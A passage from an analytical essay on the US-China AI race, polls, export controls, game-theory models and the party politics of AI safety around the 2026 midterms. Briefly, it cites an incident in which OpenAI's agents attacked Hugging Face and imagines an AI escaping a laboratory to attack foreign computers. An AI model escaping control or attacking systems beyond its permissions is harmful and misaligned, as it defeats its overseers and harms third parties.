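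American officials have also used the race to justify opposite export policies. The Biden administration sought to win by keeping advanced chips out of China, while David Sacks, under Trump, argued that America would win if the whole world, including China, ran on American technology. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed with Sacks. But talk of a race does seem to consistently make regulation at home and concessions abroad harder to defend, since both can look like helping the rival.

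### Safety advocates and export controls

Some people who feared catastrophe from AI also helped spread the idea of an AI race with China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, citing an investigation by Wired, traces the policy partly to officials who had overlapped at the White House and a Washington think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, funded work at the think tank and a programme that placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

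Dario Amodei made the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while denying their rivals chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior, AI-equipped military. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations. Soon afterwards he started an investment fund that buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

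There is a serious safety argument for the controls. They could increase the leader's lead, and in the enmity model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead makes a race safer. But the controls could also increase hostility, which makes a race more dangerous in the same model.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, gives some idea of when export controls would backfire. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is far behind, that state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is close behind, it cuts corners in the hope of getting ahead. Export controls would therefore do the most harm if they made China more hostile without keeping it far behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from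 9% to 2% in 13 months, which suggests the controls may not be keeping China far behind. But that figure compares finished models, and a country can be close on those while having far fewer chips to run them.

### What do experiments and polls show?

The best test of race messages is now history. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published it in 2019, years before most Americans had used a chatbot, in a survey for GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, they randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none:

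- A security official said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning but added an appeal to use AI for the good of all humanity.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. Most weakly agreed with both. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people who favored more military investment supported cooperation about as much as those who didn't.

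Only the Musk article made a clear difference. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27% but didn't measurably increase support for cooperation. The nationalist article had no clear effect on either answer, which counts against the idea that a few patriotic lines make people hostile. Hawking's article had no detectable effect, although it contained the same warning as Musk's. Readers may have reacted to the speaker or the appeal to humanity, or one of the six comparisons may have been significant by chance.

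This experiment can't show the effect of race framing, however, because everyone, including people who read no article, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. The researchers measured only what a further message added. A better experiment would describe the same Chinese investments to some participants as ordinary industrial policy, with no mention of a race.

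People also knew little about how the two countries compared. Only 10% thought American AI research was the best in the world and 7% said the same of China's, although the two countries led on most measures. Slightly more people rated China's research "above average" or better (52%) than rated America's that way (46%). Zhang and Dafoe warned that exaggerating China's abilities could increase tension.

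Two more recent polls seem to contradict each other. For *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND asked 2,000 people to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. Seventy-two per cent answered 6 or higher, and 37% answered 10. RAND concluded that the public agrees with the White House that winning the race should be a top national priority. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules, even if these might give China the lead.

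The wording explains most of the difference. RAND asked about American leadership by itself, while Change Research made people choose between leadership and safety. Someone who rates leadership 8 out of 10 and safety 9 would count as a supporter of the race in RAND's poll and an opponent in Change Research's. A Change Research survey from March 2025 found that this combination is common, since majorities wanted both to keep the lead over China and to have stricter rules at home, even if the rules made American companies less competitive.

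The forced choice also has a weakness, because its wording was only that strict rules could "potentially" make America lose its lead. A voter who doubts that they would can choose safety without giving up anything. A coalition of artists and musicians whose work AI threatens paid for a third poll, which also found more support for guardrails than for leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

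RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry is mainly about China and has little to do with AI. If so, people who want cooperation won't reduce that worry by explaining the technology better.

None of these polls suggests that voters are forcing their leaders to race. The pressure seems to come more from companies and officials, who also have much more influence over whether the two countries cooperate.

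### Races in a game

Simulation games let people play out a race many times, which is impossible in the real world. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and technology companies trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. An expert interviewer asked the three senior facilitators about patterns they had noticed.

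In these games, companies told governments that safety came first but often neglected it in private. Players usually split into American and Chinese blocs and generally cooperated only when a government forced them to. Deception was common even after players agreed to slow down. Races often ended with the losing side taking military action to stop the winner from using its AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, and the facilitators came to think that coordination often required a guarantee that each government, democratic or not, would keep its independence.

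The last point raises a difficulty for Amodei's entente, which would pressure authoritarian governments to become democracies. A government that expects to lose its independence if it loses the race has a strong reason to keep racing.

*The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session TIME attended in Paris, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China within an hour. The moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. That was the moderator's judgement rather than a response from Beijing, which limits what the example can show. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to make players more aware of catastrophic risks, so it is no surprise that races and crises kept happening. The results also rely on the facilitators' recollections. Giving half the teams a briefing that never mentioned a race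 could test the effect of the framing directly.

### Would rules lose the race?

Race framing makes cooperation harder partly by discouraging domestic regulation. A government that won't regulate its own companies has little to offer in a negotiation, and one that thinks every rule helps its rival will sign few treaties. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He calls the result mutually assured deregulation, in which each country removes its safeguards for fear of the other and both end up more exposed.

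He doesn't dispute that countries compete, but he argues that deregulation would make a country safer only if three assumptions were true, and that all three are false. The first is that a lead would last, but AI spreads so fast that any lead disappears within months. The second is that rules slow innovation, but good rules can speed it up by reducing uncertainty. The third is that faster development would improve security on balance, but unregulated AI could also help enemies spread propaganda or make biological weapons.

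The third argument is the most persuasive, because a dangerous model that anyone can steal or copy is dangerous no matter who built it. The second rests largely on studies of environmental law, and rules that help carmakers might still slow down an AI company. The first can also work against him, because if leads last only months, a country that pauses for six months may lose its lead, which is what opponents of regulation fear. People who expect superintelligence soon could also answer that a lead of a few months would be enough.

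According to an article in Lawfare, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI in a variety of systems and said they must accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI imperfectly aligned with human intentions.

### What if the rivalry is real?

Dropping the word "race" would not end the rivalry between China and the United States, though critics of race framing can sound as if it would. The two countries are military rivals and disagree over Taiwan, and each would have reason to worry if the other had much better AI. An American official can believe this without being persuaded by a lobbyist. Refusing to call the rivalry a race could even be dangerous if it led one side to neglect its defences.

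But racing can be unwise even when the rivalry is real. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, a country about to lose has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. Racing also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its superintelligence. People who are convinced that superintelligence would be decisive therefore have especially strong reason to fear a race to build it.

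*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when fear of catastrophe would make a moratorium be in each country's own interest. In its model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. Pausing removes the danger but slows a country down.

Take two equally capable countries. Each values a safe victory at 100, a safe defeat at 0 and a catastrophe at −300, and being ahead nearly always decides who wins. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 50. If one races while the other pauses, it wins about 82% of the time, but the risk of catastrophe reduces the value of victory from 100 to 40, so racing is worth about 33. The paper's formulas give these expected payoffs:

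| A country's choice | Its rival pauses | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 50 | −18.5 |
| Race | 32.7 | −2.5 |

Roussel and colleagues use the name Trust for a situation in which each country does best by making the same choice as the other. If each expects the other to pause, both pause and neither has a reason to cheat. If each expects the other to race, both race, although both would have preferred a pause.

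In this example, each country's best choice depends on what the other does only if a catastrophe is worth between about −890 and −160. If it is worse than that, each should pause whatever the other does, and if it is less bad, each should race. The limits become about −590 and −80 if the loser of a safe race shares in the benefits, so that losing is worth 30 to it instead of 0. Sharing the benefits of AI therefore makes it easier to agree to a pause, as does uncertainty about whether anybody can build superintelligence.

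These results suggest that race talk matters most when the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other, and has no effect when the countries are sure to race or sure to pause. An American president who keeps promising to win gives China a reason to expect the United States to race. The slogan that whoever wins AI wins everything makes cooperation even harder if people believe it, because it makes losing look worse.

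The model is more optimistic than it first appears, though, because it assumes that a pause makes AI completely safe and that one of the countries still wins afterwards, so they lose little by pausing. In reality, they might pause for ten years and still not know how to control superintelligence. The model also treats each country as one person, without elections or companies, and each country chooses only once. And if one country is well ahead, it may be rational for the leader to pause and for the other to use the pause to overtake it, which is what opponents of an American pause fear.

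A government that took a 15% chance of extinction seriously would presumably rate it as far worse than nine lost victories, and under the model it should then pause at once. No government has paused, so officials must doubt the danger, doubt that a pause would help, or care more about other things. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite the 2023 open letters, polls and a declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit that November. But they also cite Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The polls were mainly of Americans, and the model requires both countries to be afraid. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

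### Scientists talk, and then governments

Scientists from the two countries began meeting before their governments did. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction or deceive its developers. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that countries could verify.

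These meetings show that shared fear can unite people across a national divide, at least when they share a profession and none of them has to give up a product or a weapon. Whether governments listen to them is a separate question that the meetings don't settle. Talk of a race can make such contact look disloyal. When Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill in 2026 with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of a lobbying group funded by Meta suggested that legislators like him were falling for Chinese propaganda.

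American talk of a race may also make it harder for people in China to argue for AI safety. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan for AI, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is one anecdote, but it fits the prediction by critics of race framing that hawks in one country will help hawks in the other.

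Official talks nevertheless began. Earlier in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but America set the global standard, but by September he was helping to set up a dialogue with China. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations that month, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed days later to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. The two leaders also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

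Bessent set out the American aims in a speech shortly before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. He wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The incident channel could be especially useful. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a prompt warning through it might stop China from mistaking the accident for an act of war.

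The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced a modest result. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without them. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more weapons, but nobody has said what counts as a major operation or how either side would check the other's compliance.

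The two leaders also described their aims differently. Xi called for the countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. Trump told the summit that he opposed global rules that would stifle the technology, though he said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations for safety. Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump, back in Washington, announced "joint guardrails" and added that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump's administration calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.

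Race talk and cooperation can evidently coexist, even in one press conference. Bessent reconciled them by saying that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the summit, and he still wanted American companies to stay ahead, which he saw as the best defence against Chinese models. Reports of the Shenzhen meeting describe an understanding between the two leaders, but they mention no separate session of the dialogue and no limit on how fast either country may develop AI.

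## Is AI safety becoming a party-political issue?

AI safety is becoming a party-political issue faster among American politicians than among voters. Democratic and Republican voters mostly agree on particular safety rules in polls. But Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and many Democrats campaigned against the AI industry before the November 2026 midterm elections. If voters follow their politicians, a person's party may come to predict their opinion on AI risk, as it already does on climate change, and each new government could repeal the last one's rules.

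### What voters think

The fullest breakdown by party comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June.

| Proposal | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 88% | 83% |
| Action by Congress on the risk of losing control | 87% | 82% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | 84% | 83% |
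| Compulsory safety standards (the alternative was no regulation) | 82% | 77% |
| A formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Common standards with allied countries | 55% | 49% |
| National-security tests by the government | 56% | 65% |
| Limits on AI exports to hostile countries | 61% | 72% |

The sample included only about 340 Republicans, so chance could account for gaps of five or six points. Age divided voters more than party did. Among people aged 65 and over, 73% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35.

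The institute favours caution, and the wording of its questions may have pushed answers in that direction. One question offered a choice between safety standards and no regulation, but the second option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, which is not the strongest case for light rules. Few people will object to an off switch, so the parties had little room to differ on that question. The question about a formal review is more informative, because about a third of each party did not support a review and a gap between the parties could easily have appeared.

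Independent pollsters have found both agreement and division between the parties. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, cited in Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026), about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI, and about 10% were more excited than concerned. Republicans had been the more worried party in Pew's earlier surveys. An autumn 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found a clearer gap. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

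Trump attacked the warnings that September, which may have opened this gap, but the three surveys asked different questions, so they can't show a trend. Their results are also compatible, since a Republican who thinks extinction unlikely may still want an off switch as a precaution.

### From SB 1047 to the White House Accord

The first big legislative fight over AI safety took place mostly within one party. In August 2024 California's legislature, which Democrats control, passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required any company that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, keep a way to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose model caused a catastrophe. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, Meta and Google, while Elon Musk, who was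 campaigning for Trump, supported it. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it in September because it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their use was. A year later he signed a milder law by Wiener, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The parties in Washington had already begun to split over AI policy. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which they said imposed left-wing ideas, and Trump did. The Biden administration had also founded the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long.

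Britain had dropped the word "safety" four months earlier, when it renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and ministers said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. A Labour government made that change, so dropping the word doesn't always mean a victory for the right. Both bodies kept testing models for dangerous capabilities. The new names may even have protected that work from politicians who associated "safety" with policing opinions.

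Republicans in Congress did not all follow the White House. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to remove it.

The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 moved partly in the other direction. The Pulse of NH reports that Trump signed the accord and called it a "constitution" for the companies. He accepted the independent checks on models that safety advocates wanted, while dismissing their reason for wanting them. But a Republican senator who is happy with voluntary audits may still vote against compulsory ones.

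### Company money on both sides

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the 2026 elections, and each supported candidates from both parties. Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that donors including Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $125 million. Public First, led by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one, wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's main fund had raised, so the contest was partly between rival AI companies.

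They fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the fight also hurt Leading the Future. Many OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

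The two networks disagree most about whether federal law should override state laws such as Bores's. Voters don't divide by party on this either. In the June poll, only 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats wanted to bar states from regulating AI. But half of all voters would let states act until Congress does, and some might accept a weak federal law that replaced strong state ones.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

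On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but said that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from present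 models low.

Coxon's warning drew more than 170 million views, and within days the heads of rival companies were endorsing a slower pace. He had revealed no secrets. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label of whistleblower and says he only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would have to as the race tightened. Some coverage made this less clear. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes his alarm to what he saw in three years at "the lab", although he had been at Anthropic for only a few months.

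Critics soon questioned whether the announcement was as spontaneous as it looked. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) noted that the AI safety advocates Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had all shared the post within 15 minutes. In 2022 Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety groups and has invested in Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive about the resignation about 18 minutes before Coxon announced it, so someone must have briefed the paper.

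The more damaging claim came from the technology publication Pirate Wires, which reported that a public relations firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had worked with Coxon on media appearances and had sent an email trying to book him for an interview on 9 September. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* recounts that when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on going public, Coxon answered, "Not at all." Coxon has separately said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. If the firm was booking interviews with his consent, his answer to Baier was misleading. Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires, and nobody has published evidence of who, if anyone, paid for the firm's help. Its past clients include both Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI ethics researcher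 Timnit Gebru, so it would be an unlikely choice for a plot by one faction.

The other charges are weaker. Critics say Coxon spent less than two months at Anthropic and he says four, but either way he left before six months, when he would have owned shares. People who plan a public resignation often brief a newspaper and warn their friends. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes Coxon as a long-standing believer who joined the industry and then chose his moment, though he thinks Coxon's fear is sincere. Coxon did read *Superintelligence* at school. But a former colleague called him a "normal researcher", and a friend once failed to persuade him to leave pretraining on the grounds that it was dangerous. That history fits a gradual change of mind better than a long-term plan.

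### Two accounts of an influence campaign

Many of those critics went on to attack AI safety as a whole, arguing mainly that its advocates want control over the technology. The newsletter Dossier accepts that most "doomers" are sincere, but claims that the campaigners who want to halt AI and the companies that want to manage it both think people like themselves should be in charge. On this view, safety rules would create permanent gatekeepers who could shut out small companies and open models. The critics fear these gatekeepers might also decide which opinions an AI system may express, because they believe officials and technology companies stretched the word "safety" to cover censorship during the Covid pandemic.

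This resembles Richard Ngo's warning, from inside the field, that AI safety looks like a bid for power. It is a good argument against giving one company or group of auditors authority over everyone else, but less convincing against a law requiring every large developer, including Anthropic, to report accidents or submit to tests. *Dossier* also asserts that plenty of doomers have advocated terrorism, but gives no examples.

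The critics are right that the field has plenty of money. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that defends David Sacks's criticism of the resignation, lists grants from a fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn. In 2025 they included $516,000 for Encode AI, more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project and $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, which ran the June poll. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round. The newsletter concedes that no document shows him directing anyone's post. Still, when three groups with the same backer share a message, they are less independent of one another than a reader might assume.

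Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, makes the reverse accusation in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He collected over 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a cult or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more frequent right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or political groups such as Leading the Future. But some had no known connection to the industry, and a few belonged to people on the left who consider the fears hype.

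Johnston concedes that safety groups are also well funded and deserve scrutiny. His evidence shows that people who share donors or employers said similar things at similar times, but not that anyone instructed them, and his opponents' evidence has the same gap. A post with 170 million views would have drawn a burst of criticism anyway. He also looked for accounts that were promoting the attacks, so he can't say how much of the whole conversation they made up. The government's involvement is easier to establish. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". After that, a Republican official who worried about AI had to consider whether saying so would look disloyal.

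### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November (St. George, 2026, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*), and AI was one of several issues that helped them. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their choice and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more. Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

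Opposition to data centres is only loosely connected with fear of catastrophe. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed having a data centre built in their community. When the researchers asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other nuisances, 10% utility bills and 13% a general distrust of AI or its makers. Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures that limited construction, but people who voted for these measures do not necessarily support safety tests for language models.

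The same researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats for Congress, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. That doesn't show that the issue won votes, since people who had already decided against Trump's party may have turned against data centres because he praised them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost even though he had stopped new permits for data centres after earlier promoting the state as the centre of AI development. Most people who voted Republican also opposed having a data centre nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

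The success rates of the two funding networks are just as hard to interpret. When NDTV Profit counted, candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 41 of 48 races for Congress, with two still undecided, and those backed by Public First had won ten of 17. But Leading the Future had mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Both networks concentrated on primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). In South Carolina, committees linked to the industry side spent more than $4 million on a Republican senator, Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

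The elections left AI safety with more visible allies among Democrats than among Republicans. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, both won House seats as Democrats. Public First had also backed Republicans, but UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that several of them lost. A group that supports both parties can end up with allies mainly in one just because that party had a good year.

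Democrats drew a more partisan lesson and made the danger of extinction part of their argument against the rich. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey promising technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked executives who build bunkers while warning that their own products could cause extinction.

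Some Republicans were exceptions. Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on testing AI for nuclear-related risks. Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, endorsed state regulation after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

### How an issue escapes the experts

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, offers a model of what happens when a technical subject becomes an election issue. It argues that at any given time a closed subsystem, a small circle of agencies, congressional committees and interest groups, controls policy on most subjects. The members of this circle describe the subject in the same way and change its rules gradually. Occasionally a disaster, a new way of describing the problem or a popular movement draws in presidents, party leaders and the public. Policy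 can then change suddenly, after which a new circle takes over. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

Nuclear power was one of their main examples. In the 1950s a federal commission, a friendly committee of Congress and the industry controlled nuclear policy and presented the technology as progress. Critics inside and outside government later drew attention to accidents and waste, and took their case to courts, state governments and other committees. By the late 1970s the original group had lost control of the policy, and American companies had almost stopped ordering reactors.

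AI policy has followed a similar course in less time. In 2023 and 2024, company staff, government testers and a few legislators did much of the work on catastrophic risk. In Baumgartner and Jones's scheme, the Hugging Face attack was the disaster, and Coxon supplied the new description, a private gamble with everybody's lives. Data centres gave people something to oppose in their own towns.

The model explains why an issue opens up to wider debate, but public attention doesn't always divide the parties. Both parties' voters may agree, as the June poll suggests they do about an off switch. Wider debate also doesn't necessarily harm the people who want regulation. Opponents of nuclear power gained from it because they had been losing inside the subsystem.

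### The climate comparison

Many advocates fear that AI safety will become partisan, as climate policy did. In 1997 senators from both parties opposed joining a climate treaty that exempted developing countries, voting 95 to 0 against it. In the late 1990s Republican and Democratic voters were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had begun. A decade later Democrats were far more likely to say so.

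Climate campaigners had appealed to things almost everyone values, such as children's futures and polar bears, but the parties still divided over climate change. Carbon taxes and limits on drilling threatened particular industries, which spent decades funding doubt about the science. The remedies also involved more regulation and more international agreements, much like what the left already wanted. Some campaigners then took positions on unrelated disputes, which made it easier for conservatives to dismiss their climate proposals along with the rest. AI safety has wealthy opponents too, and its remedies also involve regulation and treaties.

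The main objection is that this story is largely American. In 2019 a Conservative government in Britain made net zero emissions a legal target, and in one poll nearly half of those considering voting for Reform UK, a party further to the right, favoured climate action. Both suggest that regulation doesn't automatically become a left-wing cause. People who make this objection expect AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists instead. The American poll offers some support for this, since Republicans were keener than Democrats on export controls and less keen on common standards with allies.

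AI also differs from climate change in ways that could make it less partisan. The AI industry is divided, and one of the leading companies is funding candidates who favour stricter rules. Experts are divided too. Climate experts largely agree on the basic danger, so opponents of climate action had to persuade the public to distrust them. AI experts disagree openly, which gives politicians of either party a respectable reason for doubt. That may make the issue less of a test of whether someone trusts science, or it may just make inaction easier.

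### Should the field avoid other causes, avoid attention or pick a side?

Some safety advocates want their colleagues to stop commenting on unrelated politics. They imagine an astronomer who announces that an asteroid may hit the Earth and then spends her evenings posting about housing policy. Even if she is right about housing, people will wonder how worried she really is, and those who disagree with her will trust her less about the asteroid. Safety advocates can't avoid politics altogether, because they ask governments to regulate powerful companies, but the advice is to take only the political positions that AI safety requires.

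The advice is easy to follow, but it probably offers only modest protection. Of the attacks Johnston catalogued, the accusation of belonging to the "woke left" might lose some force if advocates kept quiet about other subjects, but the attacks on effective altruism, METR and the field's funders would not. People also disagree about what counts as another cause. Some think AI is most likely to lead to catastrophe by first making a dictatorship possible, so they see the concentration of power as part of the main problem. Campaigners who want allies among workers and parents will also need to talk about jobs and children.

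A more cautious strategy is to settle as much as possible among experts before the public takes an interest. Its supporters cite the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Scientists could show the damage clearly, industry helped work out the solution, and Ronald Reagan's administration signed the treaty. But the chemical companies had begun to develop substitutes, so a ban did not threaten their survival, whereas a long halt to frontier AI development might threaten the survival of OpenAI or Anthropic.

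Delaying public attention also favours whoever already dominates the small circle handling the issue. If careful officials dominate it, public attention may spoil their work, but if the industry does, attention may be the only way to influence it. Researchers have largely lost the option of keeping the subject out of public view, because it has already featured in Senate campaigns.

Others would accept polarisation because a party that adopts AI safety brings roughly half the voters, along with donors, staff and a reason to keep the subject on the agenda. Its support can produce large laws quickly. Democrats passed the biggest climate law in American history in 2022 without one Republican vote, but Republicans cut many of its subsidies in 2025. The health insurance law of 2010 also passed without Republican votes, and it survived a determined repeal attempt in 2017, perhaps because millions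 of people had come to depend on it. No one would notice losing the benefit of a safety test that prevents an accident, so an AI law may be more vulnerable, as the climate subsidies were.

Accepting polarisation is unlikely to produce federal legislation in the next two years. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the elections, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas by themselves, but they can't regulate AI without Republicans. The strategy makes more sense in states that one party controls, and California and New York have already passed laws that apply to companies everywhere in the country. It could backfire, though, if Republicans in Congress then see overriding those laws as a way to defeat Democrats.

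### Did rhetoric cause the divide?

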